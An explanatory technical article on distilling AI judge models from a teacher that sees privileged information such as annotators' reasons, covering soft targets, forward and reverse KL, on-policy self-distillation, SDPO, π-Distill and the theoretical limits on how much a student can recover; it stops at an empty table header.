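# Training AI judges with information they will not have at test time: distillation from a teacher that sees a summary

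## Judges, teachers and information withheld at test time

An AI judge is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two answers. The score or choice is its verdict, and any written reasons for it are the rationale. Developers use judges to compare systems, filter data and supply the reward when they train other models. A judge in use usually sees little besides a prompt and the answers to it. Developers often have much more information about the cases they train it on, such as an annotator's reasons, a correct answer or a record of what happened later. Information that is available during training but not when the trained model is used is usually called privileged information.

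Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, is a way to use privileged information. A teacher model receives the case and a teacher summary, a short text containing the privileged information, and gives a verdict. A student model receives only the case and learns to reproduce that verdict. The teacher and student may be the same model with different inputs, which is called self-distillation.

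### One comparison in three situations

Suppose a recipe for four people takes 300 grams of rice, and a user asks a chatbot how much ten people need. Answer A is just "750 grams". Answer B explains in a few friendly sentences how to find the amount per person and multiply it by ten, but arrives at 700 grams. A human annotator preferred A and gave the reason in one sentence, which only the teacher sees: B explains the method well, but its total is wrong, and a cook needs the right amount.

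The sentence contains a fact, that B's total is wrong, and a preference, that this annotator valued a correct total more than a clear explanation. Any careful reader could work out the fact from the prompt. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the preference, although a student that trains on many verdicts from similar annotators might learn it.

The method involves three situations (the probabilities here are invented for illustration):

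- A judge without the summary reads the prompt and the two answers. B's fuller explanation sways it, and it gives A a probability of 0.4 of being the better answer.
- A judge with the summary reads the same material plus the annotator's sentence, and gives A a probability of 0.9. This judge is the teacher.
- A student, trained on the verdicts of the judge with the summary, reads only the prompt and the answers. On a new comparison of this kind it might give the correct answer 0.7.

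The student and the judge without the summary read the same input, so the difference in their accuracy measures the effect of training. The teacher's accuracy is the target, and the student's recovery rate is the share of the gap between that judge and the teacher that the student closes.

### Soft targets, hard targets and KL divergence

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the word distillation for moving what a large network has learned into a small one. A hard target names the right outcome and nothing else: in the rice example, "A". A soft target is the teacher's whole probability distribution: 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. A network computes such probabilities from raw scores z, one for each outcome, by

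q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. At T = 2 the teacher's 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Hinton and colleagues trained the student at the teacher's raised temperature and set it back to 1 for use. Where they knew the correct labels they added a second loss term for matching them, and generally got the best results when that term had considerably less weight.

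Their test on images of handwritten digits shows how much information soft targets can carry. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's soft targets, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the soft targets for other digits showed how much each one resembled a 3. The teacher in these experiments had no privileged information, so distillation alone can improve a student, and a student's gain does not prove that the teacher's summary helped.

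A pairwise verdict leaves less room for this effect. A soft target over ten digits grades the nine wrong answers against one another, while one over two answers adds only a single number to the hard label. That number can still show how close the two answers are. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that high probabilities for several classes can mean that an image lies close to the boundary between them. For a judge, a probability of 0.55 for answer A marks a near tie and 0.95 a clear win, but the hard label is "A" in both cases.

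To train the student, developers need a measure of how far its distribution q lies from the teacher's distribution p. The usual choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. It is called the forward KL when the teacher's comes first and the reverse KL when the student's does. For the untrained judge in the rice example, using natural logarithms, the forward KL is 0.9 log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55. The reverse KL is 0.4 log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

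| Student's probability for A (teacher's: 0.9) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

In the bottom row, the student gives B almost no probability, while the teacher gives it one chance in ten. The forward KL weights each discrepancy by the teacher's probability, so it penalises this overconfidence more than three times as heavily as the reverse KL does. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes the same contrast for longer outputs, where the forward KL pushes a student to cover all the kinds of output that the teacher favours and the reverse KL pushes it to settle on one of them. Cross-entropy, the loss that Hinton and colleagues used, differs from the forward KL only by a constant that does not depend on the student. *Overview of self-distillation and privileged information distillation* explains that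 ordinary fine-tuning on text sampled from the teacher also amounts to fitting the forward KL. If a judge writes a rationale before its verdict, developers can apply the same measure at every token.

### Learning with a better-informed teacher

The idea of privileged information is older than language-model judges, and the experiments that established it used digit images, simulated data and document rankings. *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009) starts from human teaching, in which a pupil receives explanations, comments and comparisons along with examples. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a set of lecture slides on that paper, describes one of its tests, in which a classifier had to tell a 5 from an 8 in images of ten by ten pixels. An independent expert wrote "poetic" descriptions of the training images, and the researchers turned them into 21 numerical features, including "aggressiveness"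 and "stability". The classifier had the descriptions during training but only the pixels at test time.

Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) formalize the problem in *Learning Using Privileged Information*. Ordinary training data are pairs (x, y) of a case and its label. Theirs are triplets (x, x\*, y), where x\* is additional information from a teacher, and the aim is still to learn a rule that takes only x. They argue that x\* can speed up learning, and they work this out for support vector machines, which separate two classes by a boundary. If no boundary separates the training cases without error, the machine has to estimate the N coordinates of the boundary and, for each of the ℓ training cases, a slack value that measures how badly the case violates the boundary. That makes N + ℓ unknowns with only ℓ observations. A teacher who supplied the slack values would reduce the unknowns to N. The theoretical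 bound on the error would then shrink in proportion to 1/ℓ instead of 1/√ℓ, which they estimate would reduce the number of examples needed from 100,000 to 320.

No human teacher knows slack values. Vapnik and Izmailov suppose that a good teacher's remarks make these values easy to estimate, but they call this a guess. Their figures are calculated from upper bounds on error, not measured, so they show only what could happen with an ideal teacher. If the same idea holds for judging, an annotator's reason would show which training comparisons are clear and which are exceptions, so the student would not have to learn this from the labels.

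*Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter definition. A feature z that is missing at test time counts as privileged only if it reduces the uncertainty about the label y that remains once x is known: H(y | x) − H(y | x, z) > 0, where H is entropy. This definition ignores how hard it is to compute anything from x. The fact that answer B's total is wrong is therefore not privileged, because it can be worked out from the prompt, but the annotator's preference for correctness over explanation may well be. In practice both can help the teacher, because a real judge makes arithmetic mistakes. The looser definition, information available in training but not at test time, is therefore more practical for judges.

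Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, combined this line of work with Hinton's. Their procedure, generalized distillation, trains a teacher on x\* and the labels, computes the teacher's soft targets for the training cases, and then trains a student on x to match a weighted mixture of those soft targets and the true labels. They tried it in four simulations with simple linear classifiers, 200 training cases and 50 regular features. The three accuracy columns correspond to the three situations in the rice example.

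| What the teacher's information was | With it at test time | Without it | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance of each case from the boundary, where the labels were noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| Clean versions of features that the student saw with noise | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that mattered, the same in every case | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The three features that mattered, different in every case | 96% | 55% | 56% |

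(The paper prints the last figure as 0.56, which is evidently a mistake.) The student was nearly as accurate as the teacher when the teacher's extra information corrected noisy labels or identified features that were relevant in every case. Giving the teacher clean features brought the student no statistically significant gain, because the noise in the student's input was independent of the teacher's information. When the relevant features changed from case to case, the student gained almost nothing, although the teacher was 96% accurate.

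A fixed rubric, the list of criteria a judge uses to assess answers, resembles the features that mattered in every example. An annotator's reason is more like the features that changed, since it may concern arithmetic in one comparison and tone in the next. Distillation from reasons might therefore also fail. But Lopez-Paz and colleagues attributed the failure to using a linear student on a problem that was not linear in its input, and a language model is far more flexible than that.

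Their teacher saw only the privileged information. A teacher for a judge also reads the prompt and the answers, and the evidence supports this. Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of teacher on models that rank documents by relevance to a query, which is close to judging, though the models worked from numerical features. On three public datasets, students did best when the teacher had both the privileged and the ordinary features. On two of the three, students whose teacher had only privileged features did worse than a model trained with no teacher. On one of those two, the student scored 0.205 and the model with no teacher scored 0.241, on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1.

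### Context distillation in language models

A language model can receive extra information as text in its prompt, so one model can serve as both teacher and student. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach as context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They had a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of fourteen example conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and wanted to keep its effect without having to include it. They trained the model to minimise the forward KL divergence, KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)), where C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model being trained.

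Fine-tuning a model on a prompt does not have the same effect as giving it the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list learns to predict texts like the list and does not begin a new text with 64. Similarly, a judge fine-tuned on annotators' reasons would learn to write such reasons, which is different from using them to judge.

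Part of their evaluation resembles judging. They wrote about two hundred comparisons and measured how often a model picked the better of two responses, based on the probabilities it assigned to them. The prompt raised accuracy, and the distilled model appeared to keep much of the benefit. Across all their evaluations, distillation did about as well as the prompt in many cases but not all. In live conversations, human raters chose the prompted model over the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence of a small loss from distillation.

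*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) generalised the procedure. The teacher's prompt contains detailed instructions, examples and explanations. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a filter can remove the reasoning, and the same model then learns to produce the answer from a much simpler prompt. A judge could learn its verdicts in the same way, with the rationale removed. On ten text tasks, scored by overlap with reference answers, the teacher reached 43.4. The student scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 after it, which closes about three quarters of the gap. However, the test favours the method, because the student had no instructions identifying the task before training, whereas an untrained judge is already told to compare two answers.

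Another of their experiments is more relevant to annotators' reasons. The teacher and student had the same instructions and examples, but only the teacher saw explanations of why certain outputs were right or wrong. Not every task benefited. The gain from distillation was larger on tasks where the explanations helped the teacher more, with a correlation of 0.75, so explanations that don't help the teacher are unlikely to help the student much.

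In both studies the withheld text was the same for every case in a task, so the student could learn it once, but a judge's summary changes with each comparison. Knowing that answer B got the rice wrong doesn't help with the next prompt, so the student has to learn to check totals and to judge how much a wrong one matters. Later work on language models does withhold information specific to each case. Robert and Qader trace this work back to the 2009 paper and count more than two hundred works in the field, but their review covers only mathematical reasoning, where the student writes solutions rather than judging them.

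### Why judges suit the method

Yang and colleagues write that a feature may be missing at test time because it only exists after the event or because computing it for every new case takes too many resources. Both reasons apply to judging. Past records can show whether a forecast came true or whether a customer kept a recommended product, but this can't be known when a new case is judged. Vapnik and Izmailov describe the same situation in predicting the outcome of surgery, where the files on earlier patients also include complications during and after the operation. Annotators' reasons and reference answers are missing for the second reason, since they take too much work to produce for every new case. An annotator who had to write a reason for every new comparison could as easily give the verdict, which would make the judge unnecessary.

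The form of a judge's output also helps. A mathematics student has to learn a long solution from its teacher, and may copy steps that make sense only to someone who has seen the answer. A judge can be trained on the verdict alone, without the teacher's rationale, and for a pairwise comparison the verdict is one probability. But the training cases for a judge usually have a human label already. If the annotator's sentence gives away the preferred answer, the teacher will return that label with a probability close to 1, and the student will learn little beyond the label.

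## How the teacher's judgement becomes a training target

Developers train a student from a better-informed teacher in five steps. They collect privileged material for each training case, write the teacher summary, run the teacher on the case and the summary, record a target, and train the student to match that target from the case alone.

The material the teacher sees depends on the task. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains models on mathematics problems and uses their worked solutions. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write programs and uses the error messages that appear when the programs run. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, uses human reviewers' decisions and the company's guidance on content quality. In the rice example, the material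 is the annotator's sentence.

The summary may take no work to write. Zhao and colleagues paste the worked solution into the teacher's prompt and tell the teacher to understand it, then solve the problem in its own way. Similarly, a judge's teacher could be given the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's sentence, and told to compare the answers for itself.

The teacher can either write its own judgement or assess text that the student has written. If it writes its own, developers can run it once before training, then inspect and store its judgements. If it assesses the student's text, it has to run throughout training, because that text changes as the student learns.

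The training target can be a verdict alone, a set of probabilities, a rationale with a verdict, or a probability distribution at each token the student generates. Pinterest's system scores content, so it is a judge. The token-level methods come from work on models that solve problems or carry out tasks, so applying them to a judge is an extrapolation.

### A bare verdict

In the rice example, the teacher gives answer A a probability of 0.9, and the target is just "A". The student's loss is −log q, where q is the probability it gives to A. This target carries at most one bit of information and leaves out everything in the annotator's sentence, so the student has to infer the reasons from many comparisons.

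Using the teacher's verdict as the target takes the least compute, because the teacher runs only once per comparison. The teacher can also be a commercial model that returns text but no probabilities. Most training cases already have a human label, so the verdict is useful mainly when annotators left comments without choosing an answer, or when the summary lets the teacher correct a mistaken label.

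If the training target is whichever verdict the teacher finds likelier, the student learns a wrong verdict as if the teacher were certain of it. Suppose the teacher misreads the annotator's sentence and gives B a probability of 0.55. The target is "B", just as it would be at 0.99. Developers can reduce this problem by sampling the verdict from the teacher's probabilities, so that "A" is the target in 45% of such cases. Over many comparisons, training on sampled verdicts moves the student toward the teacher's probabilities, but with more noise than training on the probabilities themselves.

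### Probabilities for verdicts or scores

Developers can record the probabilities directly by reading the teacher's raw scores for the two verdicts, z_A and z_B, at the position where the verdict appears and converting them into a soft target at a temperature of 1. Gao and colleagues use the same method to get their deployed judge's score from the tokens for a positive and a negative decision. A judge that gives marks from 1 to 5 would have a five-way target, which can show that an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 but not a 1. A teacher with a reference answer can supply such marks too.

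A bare verdict and the teacher's probability push the student by different amounts. For two outcomes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z_A − z_B is the student's probability for A minus the target. If the student's probability is 0.4, a bare verdict for A, which is a target of 1, pushes it toward A by 0.6, and a teacher's probability of 0.9 pushes it by 0.5, so the two targets have similar effects at first. Once the student reaches 0.9, the teacher's probability stops pushing it, while the bare verdict continues to push it toward certainty.

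Hesitant errors also do less damage than they would with bare verdicts. If the teacher mistakenly gives B a probability of 0.55, the target for A is 0.45, which is slightly better than the student's initial 0.4. The bare verdict "B" would have pushed the student's probability for A toward zero. Confident errors are as harmful as they are with bare verdicts. The student also copies the teacher's poor calibration. If the teacher treats every annotator's remark as decisive, it will give 0.99 in cases that were nearly ties, and the student will learn to give equally extreme probabilities without seeing the remark.

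If the teacher answers immediately and developers can read its raw scores, getting probabilities takes no more compute than getting a bare verdict. It takes more if the teacher reasons first. Once the teacher has written a rationale for A, its final probability of A is likely to be close to 1, however uncertain it was at the start. To recover that uncertainty, developers have to sample several rationales and average the final probabilities. For example, if they run the teacher ten times and nine rationales end firmly in A, the target is about 0.9.

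### A written rationale with the verdict

A rationale can teach the student how to reach the verdict. The teacher writes its reasons and its choice, and the student learns to reproduce them by supervised fine-tuning, with the loss

−Σ_n log q(y_n | x, y_<n),

where x is the case, y_n is the nth token of the teacher's text and y_<n is the text before it. For the rice comparison, a good target would be: "Ten people need 300 ÷ 4 × 10 = 750 grams. A gives this amount. B explains the method clearly but arrives at 700 grams, and a cook needs the right amount. A is better." It contains the calculation and the priority that settled the verdict, and the student could have written all of it from the prompt and the answers.

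The teacher could instead write that the annotator found B's total wrong. A student trained on such sentences would learn to cite annotators whose findings it hasn't seen. PinSieve, the Pinterest system, has rules against this. Its judge is a small vision-language model that scores an image and its accompanying text for one kind of low quality. Items that score below a threshold pass without review, and the rest go to a human reviewer. When the teacher writes rationales for training, it sees the reviewer's decision and the internal guidance. Each rationale must agree with the decision, refer only to evidence observable in the item, and not reveal the guidance.

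These rules don't guarantee an honest rationale. A teacher told that A won might miss the arithmetic and write that A is better because it is short. This rationale agrees with the verdict and cites something visible, but it teaches the student to prefer short answers. Gao and colleagues therefore give a second model the item, the rationale and the human decision, and have it audit the rationale for faults such as invented evidence, forced justification, reliance on irrelevant features and over-interpretation. Developers then keep the rationale, return it to the teacher with the auditor's comments for repair, or drop it from training.

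In a sample of rationales, the audit rated 92.2% as faithful and flagged the other 7.8%. Of those flagged, 44.4% appeared to come from errors in the human labels and were due for removal, and 38.8% were writing errors that the teacher could repair. The audit can also expose bad labels, since a teacher that has to defend a wrong decision may be unable to do so faithfully. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the filtering made the judge more accurate.

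The researchers did test the rationales themselves. All the trained models below started from the same two-billion-parameter model and used 200,000 training samples. For each, they set the threshold so that the judge's miss rate on low-quality items was as close to 10% as possible without exceeding it.

| Judge | Low-quality items missed | Items passed without review |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.74% | 10.77% |
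| Best fine-tuned model without distillation | 9.78% | 38.85% |
| Distilled, loss on the whole text | 9.30% | 40.32% |
| Distilled, composite loss | 9.59% | 42.93% |
| Distilled, composite loss and rationales | 8.71% | 46.90% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. Distillation and rationales together added about eight percentage points to the share of items passed, and the final model missed fewer low-quality items than any other. This is direct evidence that rationales can help a judge, but it covers only one quality criterion, and the table has no error bars. The table also doesn't include a student trained by a teacher that had not seen the reviewer's decision, so the gain could come from rationales in general rather than from the privileged information in them.

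When the rationale is long, the verdict contributes little to the loss. If the rationale has a hundred tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict accounts for about 1%. To address this, Gao and colleagues used a composite loss, which adds a separate loss on the decision token and an optional term that widens the gap between the scores of good and bad items. They also tried methods that train a model to prefer one whole response to another, but these brought negligible gains and were sometimes unstable, probably because the judge's score depends on a single token.

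Rationales take a lot of work to produce because the teacher has to write them and someone has to check them, but they don't have to slow the judge down in use. PinSieve reads its score from the decision token at a fixed position and uses no rationale text when it runs. A judge that reasons before its verdict has to write a rationale every time, but it can then use the calculation in that rationale.

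Fine-tuning on rationales trains the student to copy whatever the teacher writes, including its mannerisms and any references to the summary, unless developers filter the text or exclude some token positions from the loss. The student also practises continuing the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. If it writes early on that B's total is right, it has not been trained to recover from that mistake.

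### A distribution at every token of the student's own text

On-policy distillation closes this gap by letting the student write. The teacher then reads the student's text and gives, at each position, its own probabilities for the next token. In Zhao and colleagues' version, on-policy self-distillation, the same model plays both parts. With x for the case, s for the teacher summary and ŷ for the text the student writes, the loss is

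L(θ) = E_(x,s) E_(ŷ ~ p_S(·|x)) [ (1/|ŷ|) Σ_n D( p_T(· | x, s, ŷ_<n) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ_<n) ) ],

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's distributions and D is a measure of the distance between them, in their main experiments the forward KL. The procedure is:

```
keep a frozen copy of the initial model as the teacher
repeat for 100 steps:
    draw a batch of cases x, each with its summary s
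    for each case:
        the student writes y from x alone (up to 1,024 tokens)
        for each position n in y:
            p = teacher's next-token distribution given x, s, y[<n]
            q = student's next-token distribution given x, y[<n]
            loss_n = sum over tokens v of min(p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), τ)
        loss = average of loss_n over the positions
    update the student on the average loss over the batch
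```

The teacher never writes anything. It reads the student's text in a single pass, which is much faster than generating text of its own.

Suppose the student's rationale on the rice comparison begins "B shows every step, and its total of 700 grams is". For the next word, the student gives "right" a probability of 0.6 and "wrong" 0.4. The teacher, which has the annotator's sentence, gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The forward KL at this position is about 0.70, and training moves the student toward "wrong". If the student had written "right", the teacher would then assign probabilities to the words following that mistake, and might give higher ones to words that begin a correction. One comparison can therefore supply a target for the arithmetic as well as for the verdict.

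This adds something only if the judge writes a rationale. If the judge outputs just one verdict token, the teacher has no earlier text to assess, and the loss is the distance between the teacher's and the judge's verdict distributions, as with a probability target.

Another version uses only the token the student wrote, and rewards it by log p_T − log p_S. If the student wrote "right", the reward is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5. This discourages "right" but doesn't indicate that "wrong" was the better word. Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with a four-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The model solved 84.1% of problems at least once in eight attempts using full distributions, and 82.1% using the single-token version. The competition has 30 problems, so the difference is less than one problem. Full distributions need more memory, because the computer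 has to store a number for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

The student also copies the teacher's style. Zhao and colleagues compared the two distributions at mathematical words and at stylistic words such as "maybe" and "wait". In their smallest model, the average KL was 0.14 for the mathematical words and 0.85 for the stylistic ones, so most of the training signal at these words concerned style. The cap τ limits how much any one vocabulary entry can contribute at a position, and it kept accuracy from collapsing during training. A judge's teacher might likewise sound more certain because it has read the annotator's sentence. The student could copy that certainty without having seen the reason for it, and might even write as if it had read the sentence.

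Token-level targets also depend on what the teacher can understand. Zhao and colleagues note that a model cannot give useful guidance on a problem that is too hard for it, even when it sees the worked solution.

### SDPO and feedback on the student's attempt

In Zhao and colleagues' method the summary exists before the student writes. Hübotter and colleagues let it depend on what the student wrote. In their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the student attempts a question, and the feedback f on that attempt goes into the teacher's prompt. The feedback may be an error message, or a successful answer that the student produced in another attempt at the same question. For an answer y, the loss is

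L(θ) = Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ stopgrad(π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t)) ).

Here π_θ is the model, and "stopgrad" means that training treats the teacher's distribution as fixed. Without it, the teacher's distribution would drift toward the student's and stop reflecting the feedback.

```
repeat:
    draw a question x
    the student writes several answers y_1 ... y_G from x alone
    for each answer y_i:
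        collect feedback f_i
        the teacher reads x and f_i and assesses each token of y_i
        loss_i = sum over positions of KL(student ‖ teacher)
    update the student on the losses
    move the teacher's weights slightly toward the student's
```

A judge could learn from its own verdicts in this way. If the student chose B in the rice comparison, the feedback would be that the annotator chose A because B's total was wrong, and the teacher would mark the words in the student's rationale where the error began.

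The loss uses the reverse KL, although Hübotter and colleagues found a symmetric measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, more stable. Zhao and colleagues got better results with the forward KL. Their smallest model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps with the forward KL, but only to 37.5% with the reverse KL. The two methods differ in so many other ways that we can't tell from these results whether the forward or reverse KL would suit a judge better.

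The last line of the procedure, which updates the teacher, also affects accuracy. When the teacher was an exact copy of the current student, training eventually diverged, and the best accuracy on programming problems was 36.1%. A frozen teacher gave 48.8%, and two kinds of slowly changing teacher gave 49.3% and 50.6%. Most of the benefit came from keeping the teacher steady, and a smaller part from letting it improve.

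Hübotter and colleagues also tested whether the feedback helps without a separate target for each token. They averaged the teacher's assessments into one number for each answer and trained on that. This did worse than full SDPO but better than GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a question and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. Part of SDPO's gain over GRPO therefore came from the feedback.

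### π-Distill and training the teacher

All these methods assume that the teacher already knows how to use its summary. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, found that smaller models often don't. They worked with agents, models that complete tasks in many steps by calling software tools, and their privileged information came from the actions of a stronger model that had succeeded at the same tasks. Their method, π-Distill, trains teacher and student together in one set of weights. The teacher's objective is

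J_teacher = E_(o ~ π_T)[R(o)] − β KL( π_T ‖ sg(π_S) ),

where o is an output written by the teacher, R is its reward and sg again means "treat as fixed". The teacher learns to earn reward with its summary, and the second term, weighted by β, keeps it close to what the student might write. The student's objective uses the same outputs:

J_student = E_(o ~ π_T)[ (π_S(o) / sg(π_T(o))) R(o) ] − β KL( sg(π_T) ‖ π_S ).

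The ratio makes an output count for less if the student would rarely have written it. If the teacher's rationale quotes the annotator, and the student would write that text only a tenth as often as the teacher does, its reward counts for a tenth. The full objective is a mixture,

J = α J_teacher + (1 − α) J_student.

At α = 1 only the teacher trains directly, and the student improves because it shares the teacher's weights. In some of these runs the two became nearly identical and the teacher learned to ignore its privileged information. At α = 0 only the student trains directly, which works poorly if the information doesn't help the teacher from the start. Penaloza and colleagues found that α = 0.5 was the most reliable. It was the worst choice in only one of 16 combinations of model, task and privileged information, and they recommend it when there is no time to try several values.

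For a judge, the reward could be 1 when the verdict matches the human label and −1 when it doesn't. This is a problem for the teacher's objective because a teacher whose summary reveals the preferred answer can get the full reward without comparing the answers.

A reward can, however, correct for a teacher's mistake. Penaloza and colleagues also tested an on-policy method in which the student is rewarded for what it writes and penalized for departing from the teacher. *Overview of self-distillation and privileged information distillation* shows that the ideal student under this objective follows the teacher's distribution multiplied by exp(R/β). Suppose the teacher gives A a probability of only 0.3 in the rice comparison, although the annotator chose A. Without a reward, the student would learn the same 0.3, but with the reward and β = 1, its target for A rises to 0.76.

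### Results on mathematics, code and agents

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by open Qwen3 models trained with each of the three token-level methods and with reinforcement learning by GRPO. In TravelPlanner, an agent plans trips, and τ-Bench retail simulates customer service.

| Method | Model and test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
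| On-policy self-distillation | 1.7B, three mathematics competitions | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 8B, same competitions | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 |
| SDPO | 8B, LiveCodeBench programming problems | 27.9 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | 8B, TravelPlanner | 23.6 | 27.5 | 41.1 |
| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | 8B, τ-Bench retail | 3.4 | 23.9 | 30.6 |

In the first two rows, the reinforcement learning figure uses the best checkpoint for each competition, and the distillation figure uses the last. With its best checkpoints, distillation brings the 8B model to 64.8, slightly ahead of reinforcement learning. Its main advantage there is that it needs only one attempt of about a thousand tokens per problem, while reinforcement learning needs eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. π-Distill also beat a stronger baseline, an 8B model that first learned from the stronger model's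 complete reasoning and was then trained by reinforcement learning. The baseline scored 32.3 on TravelPlanner and 29.1 on τ-Bench retail.

SDPO works better with stronger models. It beat GRPO by a wide margin on the bigger Qwen3 models, but only slightly on the smaller ones, and it did worse than GRPO on an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. A small judge may likewise gain little from acting as its own teacher.

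The evidence conflicts on whether the student should learn from the teacher's text or its own. Hübotter and colleagues fine-tuned a student on the teacher's successful answers and got 42.7% on the programming problems, against 48.8% for SDPO, even though the fine-tuning needed twice as many generated answers. Penaloza and colleagues found the reverse with the 8B model. Training only the student, on the teacher's text, gave 40.7% on TravelPlanner and 31.1% on τ-Bench retail, while their on-policy method gave 37.5% and 27.3%. One likely reason is that an untrained agent almost never succeeds at τ-Bench, so its own attempts contain little worth reinforcing. A judge choosing between two answers is right about half the time even when it guesses, so its own text is more promising to train on.

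## How much of the teacher's judgement a student can recover in principle

A student that reads only the case can give only one set of probabilities for it. If the teacher would judge the same case differently with two possible summaries, the student can't match both judgements. How close it can get follows from the definition of the KL divergence, for judges as well as for other models. But most of the experiments below used models that solve mathematics problems, carry out tasks or rank products, and only those in the final part measured judges.

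### The best verdict from the case alone

Let x be the case, z the summary and c the verdict. The teacher gives q(c | x, z) and the student gives p(c | x). The student doesn't know z, so its loss is an average over the summaries that could go with x:

E_(z|x) KL( q(· | x, z) ‖ p(· | x) ).

Write q̄(c | x) = E[q(c | x, z) | x] for the teacher's average judgement. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, add and subtract log q̄ inside the expectation:

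E log(q / p) = E log(q / q̄) + E log(q̄ / p).

The first term is the conditional mutual information I(c; z | x), which measures how much the summary reveals about the teacher's verdict once the case is known. In the second term, z no longer appears inside the logarithm, so averaging over z gives KL(q̄ ‖ p). Therefore

E_(z|x) KL(q ‖ p) = I(c; z | x) + KL(q̄ ‖ p).

Only the second term depends on the student, and it is zero when p equals q̄. The best student is p\*(c | x) = E[q(c | x, z) | x], and the remaining loss is I(c; z | x).

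In the rice example, suppose half of all annotators care most about the right total and half about a clear explanation. With a note from the first kind of annotator, the teacher gives answer A a probability of 0.95, and with a note from the second kind it gives 0.05. If nothing in the case shows which kind of annotator wrote the note, the student's best probability is 0.5. The remaining loss is the entropy of that average minus the teacher's average entropy, 1 − 0.29, or about 0.71 bits. (Bits use logarithms to base 2.)

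If the prompt contains a clue that makes the first kind of annotator 90% likely, the student can assign a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and the remaining loss falls to 0.30 bits. If the teacher's probabilities are accurate, the student is right 86% of the time in these cases and the teacher 95%. Compared with an untrained judge that guesses, the recovery rate is (86 − 50) / (95 − 50), or 80%.

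*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) uses the same identity to split the gap that exists before training. If the untrained judge gives A a probability of 0.4 in the case with the clue, its expected loss is 0.95 bits. Training can remove 0.66 bits of this loss, but not the rest.

The best student is also less certain than its teacher. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the student's entropy is at least the teacher's average entropy. In the example with the clue, the student's entropy is 0.58 bits and the teacher's is 0.29, so a student as confident as its teacher on such cases is overconfident.

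In practice each training case usually has only one summary. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) argues that the summary still counts as uncertain because the student can't see or derive it. The student then averages across similar cases. A student that trains on the same cases for long enough could memorise the teacher's verdicts and push its training loss below the limit, but this wouldn't help it with new cases.

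The remaining loss doesn't translate directly into wrong verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which the hidden information only selects between two wordings that work equally well, so the mutual information is positive but the student loses nothing that matters. Similarly, if the teacher gives A a probability of 0.95 with one note and 0.70 with another, about 0.09 bits of loss remain, but teacher and student choose A every time. Conversely, if every summary leads the teacher to the same uninformative answer, the mutual information is zero but the student still learns nothing useful.

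### What changes with the reverse KL

With the student's distribution first, the expected loss is

E_(z|x) KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x) − Σ_c p(c | x) E[log q(c | x, z) | x].

The best student is the normalised geometric mean of the teacher's distributions, g(c | x) = exp( E[log q(c | x, z) | x] ) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is because the loss equals KL(p ‖ g) − log Z, which is smallest when p = g. The remaining loss is −log Z, which is not the mutual information.

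Suppose two summaries are equally likely, and the teacher gives A a probability of 0.95 after seeing one and 0.10 after seeing the other. A student that minimizes the forward KL gives A the ordinary average, 0.525. A student that minimizes the reverse KL uses normalized geometric means instead. These means are √(0.95 × 0.10) = 0.308 for A and √(0.05 × 0.90) = 0.212 for B, so the student gives A a probability of 0.308 / (0.308 + 0.212), or about 0.59.

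| Teacher's probability for A with each summary | Best student, forward KL | Best student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
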